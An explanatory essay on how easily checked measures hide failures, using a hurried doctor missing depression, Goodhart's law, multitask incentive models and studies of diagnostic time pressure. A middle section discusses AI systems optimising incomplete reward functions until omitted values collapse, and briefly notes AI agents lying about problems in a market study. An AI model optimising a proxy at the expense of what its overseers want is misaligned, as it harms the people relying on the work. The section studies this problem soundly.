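# Checkable measures and hard-to-verify outcomes: how judging by what is easy to check can hide serious failures

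## What is the difference between a checkable measure and the outcome it stands for?

A checkable measure is a figure, such as the number of patients a doctor sees in a day, that a supervisor can easily get and use to judge work whose real result is harder to observe. Schools use exam results this way, police forces use the share of crimes they solve, and companies that build AI systems use automatic tests of the systems' answers. Such figures often track the real result well enough to be useful. But when the work fails in a way that doesn't affect the figure, the supervisor stays satisfied and the harm continues.

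Suppose a clinic manager tracks each doctor's patients seen per day, waiting times, completed records and patient satisfaction scores. One doctor is running late and has ten minutes for a patient with back pain. The doctor examines the back, finds nothing urgent, prescribes a painkiller and writes up the visit. The patient is also depressed. People with depression often see a doctor about pain or tiredness and don't mention their mood, so somebody has to ask, and this doctor doesn't. The patient goes home fairly pleased. The manager's screen shows one more patient seen on time, with a complete record and quite possibly a top satisfaction score.

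The manager here is the *overseer*, meaning whoever judges the work and decides on pay, training or deployment. A health insurer, a regulator, an AI developer or an ordinary user of an AI system can also be an overseer. Each of the four figures is a *proxy*, an easy-to-check measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The *intended outcome* is what the overseer wants the work to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. In a clinic, that is something like patients having their illnesses found and treated.

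The booking system counts patients at almost no cost. To find out whether this one visit was good, the manager would have to pay a second clinician to interview the patient at length, including about mood, and compare the findings with the doctor's notes. The time, money and expertise this takes are the *verification cost*, and no manager could do this for every visit. The harm also may not come to light by itself. Suppose the patient stops working eight months later. Tracing that harm back to the decision that caused it, which is called *attribution*, would require someone to connect the lost job with a question that nobody asked at a routine appointment about something else.

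The missed depression is a *hidden failure*, meaning a failure of the intended outcome that leaves the proxy unchanged or improved. It is more worrying when the proxy improves. Asking about mood can lead to a fifteen-minute conversation, so a doctor who doesn't ask sees more patients and keeps waiting times shorter. The doctor who asks will look slightly worse on two of the manager's four figures.

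Failures can also stay hidden in routine office work. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its payments on surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet. Writing to the physician about an ambiguous claim would have put another of the company's standards at risk, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company's measure of accuracy did not distinguish the resulting overpayments from correct payments.

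### Why an outcome can be hard to verify

Some outcomes appear long after the work has been judged. A doctor who treats high blood pressure is trying to prevent a stroke that might otherwise happen in fifteen years. An AI system may write software that passes every test on the day of delivery but is so tangled that a change a year later takes a month instead of a day. Overseers usually respond by measuring something earlier on the way to the outcome, but Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the relation between the two may be unknown. In Manheim's example, the aims of education include a satisfying life, fitness for the future job market and informed citizens. In the meantime, schools and colleges can count grades and completion rates, which correlate poorly with those aims.

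Measures can also miss failures because they are rare. Back pain is very common, and very occasionally it comes from pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which can cause permanent paralysis or incontinence unless a surgeon operates quickly. A doctor who never checks for this may go years without a bad result, so one year's figures will not distinguish that doctor from a careful colleague. Similarly, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every hundred thousand conversations, a tester who reads a thousand of them has about a one in a hundred chance of finding even one bad answer.

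Even when an outcome is common and prompt, it can have too many causes to show whether someone did good work. Whether a depressed patient recovers depends on the treatment, but also on money, family and luck, and some people recover with no treatment. So neither a recovery nor a relapse shows how well the doctor did. Similarly, if a company's sales rise after its staff start drafting marketing plans with an AI system, the cause may be the plans or a competitor's price increase.

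Sometimes all the evidence is available but the overseer can't interpret it. Anyone with the file can look at a chest X-ray, but it takes a radiologist to judge whether the report on it is right. People usually ask an AI system for a legal opinion because they aren't lawyers, so they can tell that the answer came quickly and reads well, but not whether it is right.

The back-pain visit involves an *omission*, a failure to do something needed, such as asking a question or ordering a test. A pharmacist or a later doctor may spot a wrong prescription in the record, but a question that nobody asked leaves no entry, and every field can still be complete. Similarly, an AI-written contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause reads as smoothly as one that includes it. The reader could discover the gap only by going through the contract, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Waiting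 helps with late outcomes, large samples help with rare ones, and experts can be paid to judge outcomes that require expertise. To find an omission, someone generally has to go back to the patient or the contract and do part of the work again. Depression is not rare, but the clinic case has all the other difficulties.

Overseers use whatever is easy to measure, but easy to measure "is rarely the same as important", as Manheim puts it. In one of Manheim's examples, which is close to current AI practice, counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs.

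### Noise, neglect and gaming

Cheating can make a proxy look good when the outcome is bad, but so can noise in the proxy or honest neglect of whatever it leaves out. People often suspect cheating, but what an overseer should do depends on the cause.

A noisy measure is wrong by chance. If only twelve patients fill in the satisfaction survey this month, one person's bad morning can shift the doctor's average. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the true goal. An overseer who picks out the highest values of M picks out good work and good luck together, so the work will on average be worse than its score. How much worse depends on how noisy the measure is. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, and the noise averages out to zero, then

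expected G − average = (M − average) × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)),

where var stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. When real quality and chance contribute equally to the spread of scores, the fraction is one half, and a doctor who scores 10 points above average is on the best estimate only 5 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign. Top scorers are still better on average than the rest, and surveying more patients shrinks the noise.

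More data of the same kind does nothing about neglect. The booking system already counts patients per day more or less exactly, so there is little noise to reduce. The doctor who doesn't ask about mood has ten minutes, a full waiting room and a list of tasks that somebody will check. The doctor does those tasks first and then runs out of time. Researchers have looked for this pattern in studies of hurried doctors. Such a doctor may care a great deal about depressed patients and still neglect them without deciding to or even noticing.

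Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy and a goal can diverge into four categories, none of which is honest neglect. Their nearest equivalent is the "cobra effect", named after a story, perhaps untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, an overseer offers an incentive, and the worker's new goal becomes the old goal plus the overseer's measure. The doctor still wants to help patients but now also wants a good patient count. These two aims compete for the same ten minutes, so the care of patients can suffer without any deceit. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra effect as an "adversarial" failure, which describes the cobra breeders better than the doctor.

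Gaming means deliberately improving the proxy by steps that do nothing for the outcome. Young (2025), in *goodharts law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department with a six-month target for waiting times. When the six months are nearly up, the department sends its patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the waiting period. The department meets its target, but the patients still haven't had their operations. This anecdote from a personal blog is no evidence of how common the practice is, but it does show what distinguishes gaming, which is that someone knowingly uses the gap between proxy and outcome.

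An auditor can catch that department by checking waiting lists for restarted clocks. In the hurried doctor's clinic, the same auditor would find every record accurate, and a penalty for false reporting would change nothing because nobody has reported anything false. The two cases are harder to tell apart in practice, because a doctor may notice that questions about mood make the afternoon run late, ask them less often, and at some point know full well that she is avoiding them to save time.

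### Where these ideas come from

Most of the vocabulary dates from the 1970s. In a 1971 speech, the social scientist Daniel Yankelovich named the "McNamara fallacy" after Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company and then the US Defense Department during much of the Vietnam War. Yankelovich described four steps: people measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally conclude that it doesn't exist. The newsletter writer Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, retells an example from Yankelovich's work for Ford. The company received research on what small cars meant to people, along with less significant demographic figures, and kept only the figures. Manheim describes a related error, surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal. Both errors are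 the overseer's own, and a manager who makes them won't look for missed depression even when there is money to do it.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. The Bank had found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and cited it as one reason to lift direct controls on bank lending in 1971. The relation broke down within a couple of years. In 1975 Goodhart wrote, half as a joke, that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) traces this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, who was following Keith Hoskin. A measure can also hide a failure without any such collapse.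 Even before anyone made it a target, the number of patients a doctor sees may have had little to do with how many depressed people the doctor identifies.

The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it describes. Some US police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes corrupted the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to many unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed, which distorted justice. Campbell's closest parallel to the hurried doctor is an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led them to conduct quick, ineffective interviews without anyone having to falsify anything.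 Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

In an article first published in 1975, Kerr blamed rewards. Managers hope for one kind of behaviour and reward another, partly because they are drawn to "objective" criteria and partly because some parts of a job are much more visible than others. Kerr also argued that doctors are so afraid of calling a sick person well that they tolerate many errors of the opposite kind. A missed illness can bring guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, whereas unnecessary treatment brings in income. This implies that doctors should diagnose too much depression, which seems to contradict the clinic case. But the deterrent works only when somebody can trace the missed illness to the doctor, and Kerr was thinking of patients who embarrass the doctor by "dying abruptly". Missed depression is much harder to trace, so the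 same doctor could order too many scans for fear of a tumour and ask too few questions about mood.

Kerr also granted that some people do the unrewarded part of their job well because they care about it. In such cases the person handing out the rewards "is only a fortunate bystander", like a clinic manager whose doctors ask about mood without being rewarded for it. Economists have since built a formal model of how workers divide their effort when only part of the job pays.

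## Why does effort leave the tasks that nobody can check?

Economists used to model a job as a single task. The worker dislikes effort, and the employer sees a somewhat noisy measure of output and pays a bonus based on it. In this model, the only reason to keep the bonus modest is that noise makes the worker's income risky. If jobs were like that, employers with a decent measure of output would nearly always pay by it, yet many pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the worker has more than one task.

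Their first example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks. The school values both but can measure only one, and it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on that measure. Each hour the teacher spends on one task makes it harder to find an hour for the other. The bonus therefore gets the teacher to work more, as in the older theory, but it also shifts effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one, which is the *multitask problem*.

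### Fifteen minutes with one patient

To see the second effect alone, take a doctor who has T minutes for a patient and no more to give. The doctor spends m minutes on work that the manager can check, such as examining the back and completing the record, and h minutes probing for hidden illness. The true value of the visit is √m + √h, where the square roots mean that the first minutes of either kind of work do the most good. The doctor cares equally about both kinds but also earns a bonus b on the checkable part, and so maximises

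(1 + b)√m + √h, where m + h = T.

At the best split, an extra minute is worth the same to the doctor in either kind of work. That minute is worth (1 + b)/(2√m) in checkable work and 1/(2√h) in probing. Setting the two equal gives m/h = (1 + b)².

| Minutes | Bonus | Split (m and h) | Measured part, √m | Hidden part, √h | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 5.48 |
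| 15 | 1 | 12 and 3 | 3.46 | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

Suppose the clinic introduces the bonus and also cuts visits from fifteen minutes to ten. The measured part rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.83, while the hidden part falls by almost half. Most of the damage comes from the shorter visits, which alone would lower the true value from 5.48 to 4.47. The bonus lowers it by only another 0.23, but its worse effect is to hide the damage from the shorter visits. Without the bonus, the measured part would have dropped to 2.24, and the manager would have seen that something was wrong.

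The example doesn't prove that short visits are bad, because the doctor can now see six patients an hour instead of four, and six visits worth 4.24 each add up to more than four worth 5.48 each. But even with the extra patients, the value of the hidden part falls from about 11 an hour to 8.5. The square roots also favor the hurried doctor, because they make two minutes of probing half as valuable as eight. If a useful conversation about mood takes at least five minutes, two minutes may achieve nothing.

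### When the best bonus is zero

This doctor already values both kinds of work and has no spare minutes, so any bonus can only misdirect effort, and the best bonus is zero. Most workers can also work more or less hard, which gives the employer something to buy. For that case Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula. With d, k and σ² as shorthand, it reads

best bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k).

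B₁ is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The letter d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each unit of measured work added. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and k is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of measured work.

The bottom half of the formula comes from the older theory, in which the bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisier. The top half is new. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 2, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 4, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The employer then gains 2 and loses 2, so the best bonus is zero, and a more exact measure would not change that. If the worker drops more than half a unit, the formula gives a negative bonus, which means the employer would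 like to pay the worker to do less of the measured task. When workers can freely lower their own figures, they would collect that payment without doing any more of the other task, and Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer may do best to pay no bonus even on a perfectly reliable measure of useful work.

They also prove a more drastic result about a building contractor. A homeowner wants the job finished on time, which is measurable, and also wants care and attention to detail, which aren't. Three assumptions matter:

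- Without any care, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual it is.
- An hour on one task costs the contractor exactly as much as an hour on the other.
- The contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how the homeowner wants it divided.

With no bonus, the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix and get it. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more from every hour moved to punctuality, so the contractor moves all the hours there and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The doctor in the example reacted less strongly because the doctor cared about the hidden part of the work, and cared more about each minute spent on it as those minutes became scarce.

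Holmstrom and Milgrom cite contracts as evidence. Home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality, though delays are common and miserable, whereas commercial builders, whose clients can specify and monitor quality, often accept such clauses. Owners of fast-food franchises keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay, perhaps because the company fears they would neglect the long-term value of the business. These patterns fit the model but don't confirm it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer another explanation for the renovation contracts, that homeowners keep changing the design. And because a contract shows only what an employer feared, researchers have to study the work itself to find out whether people shift their effort, as in studies of health systems that began to pay doctors by results.

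Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak incentives. A clinic could, for example, have a salaried nurse ask about mood. Dividing the work this way is harder when the clue to a patient's depression comes up while the doctor is examining the patient's back.

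Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Risk comes from noise. Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises true value. A simplified case shows how much value distortion alone can lose. Suppose a worker does nothing without a bonus, finds two equally valuable tasks equally hard, and can work on one without making the other harder. The employer has an exact figure for only one of them. At best, the employer gets full effort on that task and none on the other, which yields half the value that a figure covering both would. More precise counting can't recover the other half, because the figure is already exact. An expert's in-depth review of six of a doctor's visits gives a much noisier figure than a year's patient count, but it may match good care far better.

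### Services that the buyer cannot judge

The manager's poor figures would matter less if patients could recognise bad care and go elsewhere, as customers do in many markets. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) explains that people can inspect clothes before buying them and find out about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced economists to *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the term differently, for anything where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The back-pain patient's care fits both definitions. She doesn't know that someone should ask about her mood, and when nobody does, she goes home without realising that her care fell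 short.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, distinguish three ways an expert can wrong a customer. A car mechanic can replace a whole cooler when a new gasket would do (overtreatment), replace the gasket when the car needs a new cooler (undertreatment), or fit a gasket and charge for a cooler (overcharging). In the basic theory, under some further conditions, the market prevents all three if either the expert has to solve the problem (liability) or customers can check which service they received (verifiability). When customers can check, competition pushes experts towards prices that earn the same profit on either repair.

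Neither safeguard does much for the patient with depression. Liability works only if somebody eventually learns that the problem remains and traces it to the visit. Verifiability would only let her confirm that she received a back examination and a painkiller, which she did. The basic theory also leaves out the step that failed, diagnosis, because most of these studies assume that the expert learns the customer's problem without effort or error. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) makes the same assumption about AI agents, so its experts can lie about the problem but can't fail to look for it.

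In a smaller group of models, a proper diagnosis takes effort that the customer can't see. In one by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, customers consult experts until two agree, since two experts who are guessing will practically never name the same service. This can't make every expert careful, because customers would then stop paying for second opinions and experts would have no reason to be careful. At best, experts in the model diagnose properly some of the time. The model also depends on agreement being a sign of effort, but two hurried doctors could both diagnose simple back pain because it is the obvious diagnosis.

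Most of the field evidence on credence goods concerns unnecessary services. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. When the patient mentioned that other dentists would be looking at his X-ray online, the rate fell only from 29% to 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that experts use their advantage over customers, though here they offered too much care rather than too little, as in the missed depression. Patients can't tell when a dentist earns money from an unnecessary filling or when a hurried doctor saves time by not asking a question.

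### Optimising a proxy that leaves something out

People who design AI systems face a version of the employer's problem. They write a reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour in training, and it will leave out some of what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such formulas to employment contracts, which never cover everything, and concludes that researchers should plan for the gap instead of hoping to close it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how bad the gap can get. Unlike the doctor, their agent optimises only the proxy.

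In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, such as the diversity of the videos on a website or the well-being of its users. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers, and the agent maximizes that proxy.

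Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. In the fifteen-minute visit, a doctor who cared only about the measured part would spend all fifteen minutes on it and none on probing, which would reduce the visit's value from 5.48 to 3.87.

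Their main theorem describes how far optimising an incomplete proxy can lower true utility. It assumes *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns of a suitable kind guarantee compactness. Given this condition, full optimisation of the proxy will bring true utility down to any given level or below, however terrible, if the lowest possible value of any one omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is always some incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

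One example is a website whose designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the proxy is built from any other pair of the four.

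The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the proofs but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one respect, because the theorem predicts disaster only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y, floors at zero and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Compactness holds, and the agent drives beauty to zero and ends with a utility of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each good, which gives a utility of 6, but better than starting with 2 of each, which gives 4. Similarly, if the doctor in the clinic had been spending three minutes on each kind of work and wasting the rest, a visit would have been worth 3.46, and even spending the whole visit on what the manager measures would be an improvement.

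Neth also finds the compactness condition too strong, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we compress the utilities in the example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than which. The agent still sacrifices all the beauty, and the world that began with 3 of each still ends up worse off. But compactness no longer holds, so the theorem can't explain the loss.

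Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best possible state of the world has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then never reaches a best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. The doctor who starts with an even split of fifteen minutes meets this stronger condition, because no visit without any probing is worth more than 3.87, but the doctor who wastes nine minutes does not.

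Neth's conditions explain the harm better than compactness does, but they assume more of the conclusion. An overseer who claims Actual Balance must already believe that losing the omitted thing entirely would outweigh any gain in the rest. That seems true of a clinic that never looks for depression, but not of a warehouse that neglects the decoration of its boxes. So the mathematics can't show that incomplete measures are harmful in general. Someone has to find out how much the omitted part matters and how far it can fall. The results also describe only where optimisation ends up, and Neth admits that they don't indicate how soon the harm begins.

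### Where the argument weakens

The tasks may help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, d is then negative, because more measured work brings more unmeasured work with it. In the earlier example with values of 2 and 4, if each unit of measured work adds half a unit of the other kind instead of displacing it, the top half of the formula comes to 4 instead of zero, and a substantial bonus makes sense. A teacher may find it easier to teach reasoning to a class that has mastered the basics. A doctor who has to record how a patient sleeps can easily go on to ask about mood. Whether the tasks help each other depends on how people do the work, and that can change. With only five minutes left, the same doctor may record the answer about sleep without asking about mood.

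Professional motivation can also counteract a bonus. If the doctor gives the hidden part a weight w, she maximises (1 + b)√m + w√h, and the best split becomes m/h = ((1 + b)/w)². With b = 1 and w = 2, she is back to 7.5 minutes of each. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe several laboratory experiments in which physicians gave up income to benefit patients, though some gave up much more than others, and medical students did so more than other students. In another experiment they cite, by Dulleck and colleagues, almost 30% of the people playing experts provided the right service in all 16 rounds, even though cheating paid better and nothing prevented it. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also report a warning by Green that some ways of paying doctors can crowd out the wish to do good work. And even a devoted doctor may not probe for an illness that she has no reason to suspect.

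Fixed wages also depend on this motivation, because removing a bonus takes away a reason to neglect the hidden task without giving the worker a reason to do it. *The Greedy Doctor Problem*, a thought experiment from a blog, describes a doctor who cares only about money and a patient who can't check the diagnosis. The doctor always finds a disease if paid for each one found, and always gives a clean bill of health if paid for that. If the fee is flat, the diagnosis has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid this problem by assuming that their contractor willingly does some work, in whatever mix the homeowner asks for.

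The size of the bonus also matters a great deal. In the fifteen-minute visit, a bonus of b = 1 lowers the true value by about 5%, while a bonus a tenth as large lowers it by about 0.1%. For small bonuses, the loss grows roughly with the square of the bonus, because the first minutes the doctor moves from probing to checkable work were worth hardly any more in probing. If the bonus also gets the doctor to stay longer with each patient, the extra time makes up for the loss once the visit grows by two seconds under the small bonus, or by a minute and forty seconds under the large one, leaving aside the cost of the doctor's time. A bonus on patients seen per day would shorten visits instead.

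Picking the top scorers is fairly safe when errors follow a bell curve, but it can go badly wrong with other kinds of error. Suppose a clerical error occasionally adds 500 patients to a doctor's yearly total. The doctor at the top of the list will then almost certainly be one whose total was inflated this way, and will on average be no better than the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small increases in the proxy also increase true utility if the agent wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The designers can let the system run for a short time, revise the proxy and repeat. Neth objects that this requires them to measure every attribute and to know how much each one matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which is to run the optimisation, stop when things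 start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues have proposed similar early stopping for AI systems that learn from rewards.

Even this rule requires someone to notice when true value starts to fall, which Neth concedes is often hard, especially when the effects come late or have other possible causes. In the fifteen-minute visit, a bonus of b = 1 raises the measured part from 2.74 to 3.46 but lowers the true value from 5.48 to 5.20, so a manager who watches only the measured part would have no reason to stop.

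## What does time pressure do to a doctor's decisions?

The divided-effort model predicts that a doctor with too little time will keep up the work that somebody checks and put less effort into the rest. To find out whether real doctors do this, some researchers have deliberately hurried doctors and counted their mistakes, while others have searched the records of ordinary clinics for visits cut short by something unexpected.

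### Hurrying doctors on purpose

Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, gave eight written cases to 44 third- and fourth-year internal medicine residents at three Saudi hospitals. Each case included a patient's history, symptoms, examination and test results, and the resident typed in the most likely diagnosis. One randomly chosen group worked under time pressure. These residents read instructions to imagine a busy emergency room, and after each case the screen showed how much work and how little time remained, with messages such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". The messages didn't depend on how fast a resident worked, and there was no real time limit. The other group's instructions didn't mention time.

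The analysis left out one extremely slow resident from each group. The remaining 23 residents under time pressure spent an average of 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 seconds for the 19 who were not under pressure. On a scale where a correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5, the residents under pressure averaged 0.33 and the others 0.51. So the residents under pressure spent a little over a third less time on each case, and their average score was about a third lower.

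Alqahtani and colleagues describe diagnosis as quick recognition followed by slower checking. Time pressure might cut the checking short, or it might leave the doctor with fewer ideas to check. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2018) gives some support for the second possibility, because doctors under time pressure felt more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternatives. That would matter for the patient with back pain, because a doctor who settles on the first explanation never considers depression.

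Doctors who don't know an answer can look it up, but that takes time. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, tested 109 people, of whom 85 were final-year medical students and the rest physicians and nurses. They were asked 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy. Participants answered first from memory and then with a search engine for medical papers, which they could use for three, six or nine minutes per question. After each question, they rated whether they had had enough time. Searching raised their share of right answers from 31% to 41% when they felt they had too little time, and from 36% to 65% when they felt they had more than enough. They were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when they felt rushed.

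The 41% and 65% may overstate the effect of a time limit. The researchers assigned the limits at random, but these figures come from comparing answers by how rushed people felt. If the evidence on a question is hard to find, people are more likely to run short of time and also more likely to get the answer wrong, whatever the limit.

Other experiments found no loss of accuracy, including two reviewed in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020). Norman and colleagues split 204 doctors into two groups, asking one to work quickly but accurately and the other to be thorough. The quick group took about 30% less time, and both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right. Monteiro and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors and also found no significant difference in accuracy.

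Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave some of their 39 emergency doctors a 62-second countdown to read each of two cases. Hardly anyone recognised the lung disease in one case, so the results come from the other, a blood clot in the lung. The countdown made the doctors faster but had no significant effect on whether they listed the clot among their three likeliest diagnoses (P = .09). Only seven of the 39 failed to list it, so a sizeable effect could easily have gone undetected. The presentation of the case did have a significant effect. One version put the typical clues at the start in familiar terms, and the other scattered them in vaguer language. A depressed patient who talks only about back pain is an extreme example of the vaguer version.

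A study can find no effect of time pressure because it applied too little. In an earlier experiment with 37 residents, Alqahtani used the coloured bars without the messages. The residents under pressure spent only about 12 seconds less on each case, a difference that could be due to chance, and were just as accurate as the others. Because they barely sped up, the experiment couldn't show whether working faster affects accuracy.

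That doesn't explain Norman's result, because Norman's quick group really was quicker. Alqahtani and colleagues suggest that Norman's cases were too hard for extra time to help. In their own study, the gap between the groups was no longer significant when they looked at only the four hardest of the eight cases, or when they looked at only the more experienced half of the residents. They conclude that pressure does most harm when a case is neither obvious nor very hard and the doctor is not yet very experienced. This is plausible, but they split the data after seeing the main result, and the groups were small. On the hardest cases the P value was .08, which is weak evidence that pressure made no difference.

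### Speed that a doctor chooses

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the idea that haste causes errors. In the study, 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States each diagnosed eight written cases with no time pressure. The researchers tried to mislead the residents by first showing them similar cases with different diagnoses. This didn't work, so they compared all the correct answers with all the incorrect ones. Residents took an average of 115 seconds over a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds over an incorrect one. Faster residents being better doctors can't explain this difference, because the study compared each resident's correct answers with that same resident's incorrect ones.

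But the residents chose their own speed, and people tend to be quick when they recognise something. Suppose a doctor sees equal numbers of easy and hard cases. The easy ones take one minute each and the doctor gets 90% of them right, while the hard ones take three minutes and the doctor gets 40% right. Correct diagnoses then take 1.6 minutes on average and wrong ones 2.7 minutes. Now suppose the clinic limits every case to one minute, and accuracy on the hard cases drops to 20%. Although the doctor's quick diagnoses were more often correct before the limit, overall accuracy falls from 65% to 55%.

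Staal and colleagues accept that differences in difficulty could explain part of their result, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the residents were poor judges of their own accuracy. But the residents rated the cases they got right as less complex and less effortful, as one would expect if those cases were easier for them. The study is good evidence against telling doctors to slow down on everything. Experiments that impose a faster pace are more relevant to a manager considering cutting visits from fifteen minutes to ten.

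Residents who were more confident in their diagnoses were hardly more accurate than the rest, so they may not know which cases need extra time. This matters for that manager too, because doctors who can't tell which cases are difficult can't limit the damage from shorter visits by hurrying through simple cases and saving the time for difficult ones.

### When a clinic runs late

Doctors in a real clinic have options that these experiments don't allow, such as working through lunch or asking the patient to come back next week. But they also cut visits short. In a study of 23,635 visits to three outpatient clinics at Johns Hopkins, doctors spent less time face to face with patients when the clinic was running late (described in Becker's Hospital Review, *Physicians spend less face-to-face time with patients when clinic is running behind*).

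The effect of time pressure on care is hard to measure. Sicker patients get longer visits, so a simple comparison could make long visits look harmful. Doctors with crowded schedules may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Researchers therefore look for chance delays that are unrelated to the next patient.

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Primary Care Physician Decision Making* (Freedman and Golberstein, 2017) proposed studying these effects through unexpected changes to a doctor's schedule. If the clinic squeezes in another patient at nine, for instance, the patient at eleven may get less of the doctor's time but is no more or less ill than before. The full study, *Docs with their eyes on the clock?* (Freedman, Golberstein and colleagues, 2021), applied this method to the records of a large American health system. Under greater time pressure, doctors recorded fewer diagnoses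 per visit, and patients had more follow-up care, both scheduled and unscheduled. There was also some evidence of less preventive care and more low-value care.

Neprash (2017), in *Better Late Than Never?*, used a different chance event, the time at which the doctor's previous patient arrived. Doctors who fell behind shortened their appointments, carried out fewer procedures and recorded fewer diagnoses. Their patients were also more likely to return within two weeks. Two different methods led to the same two main findings, so either finding is less likely to be a quirk of the method.

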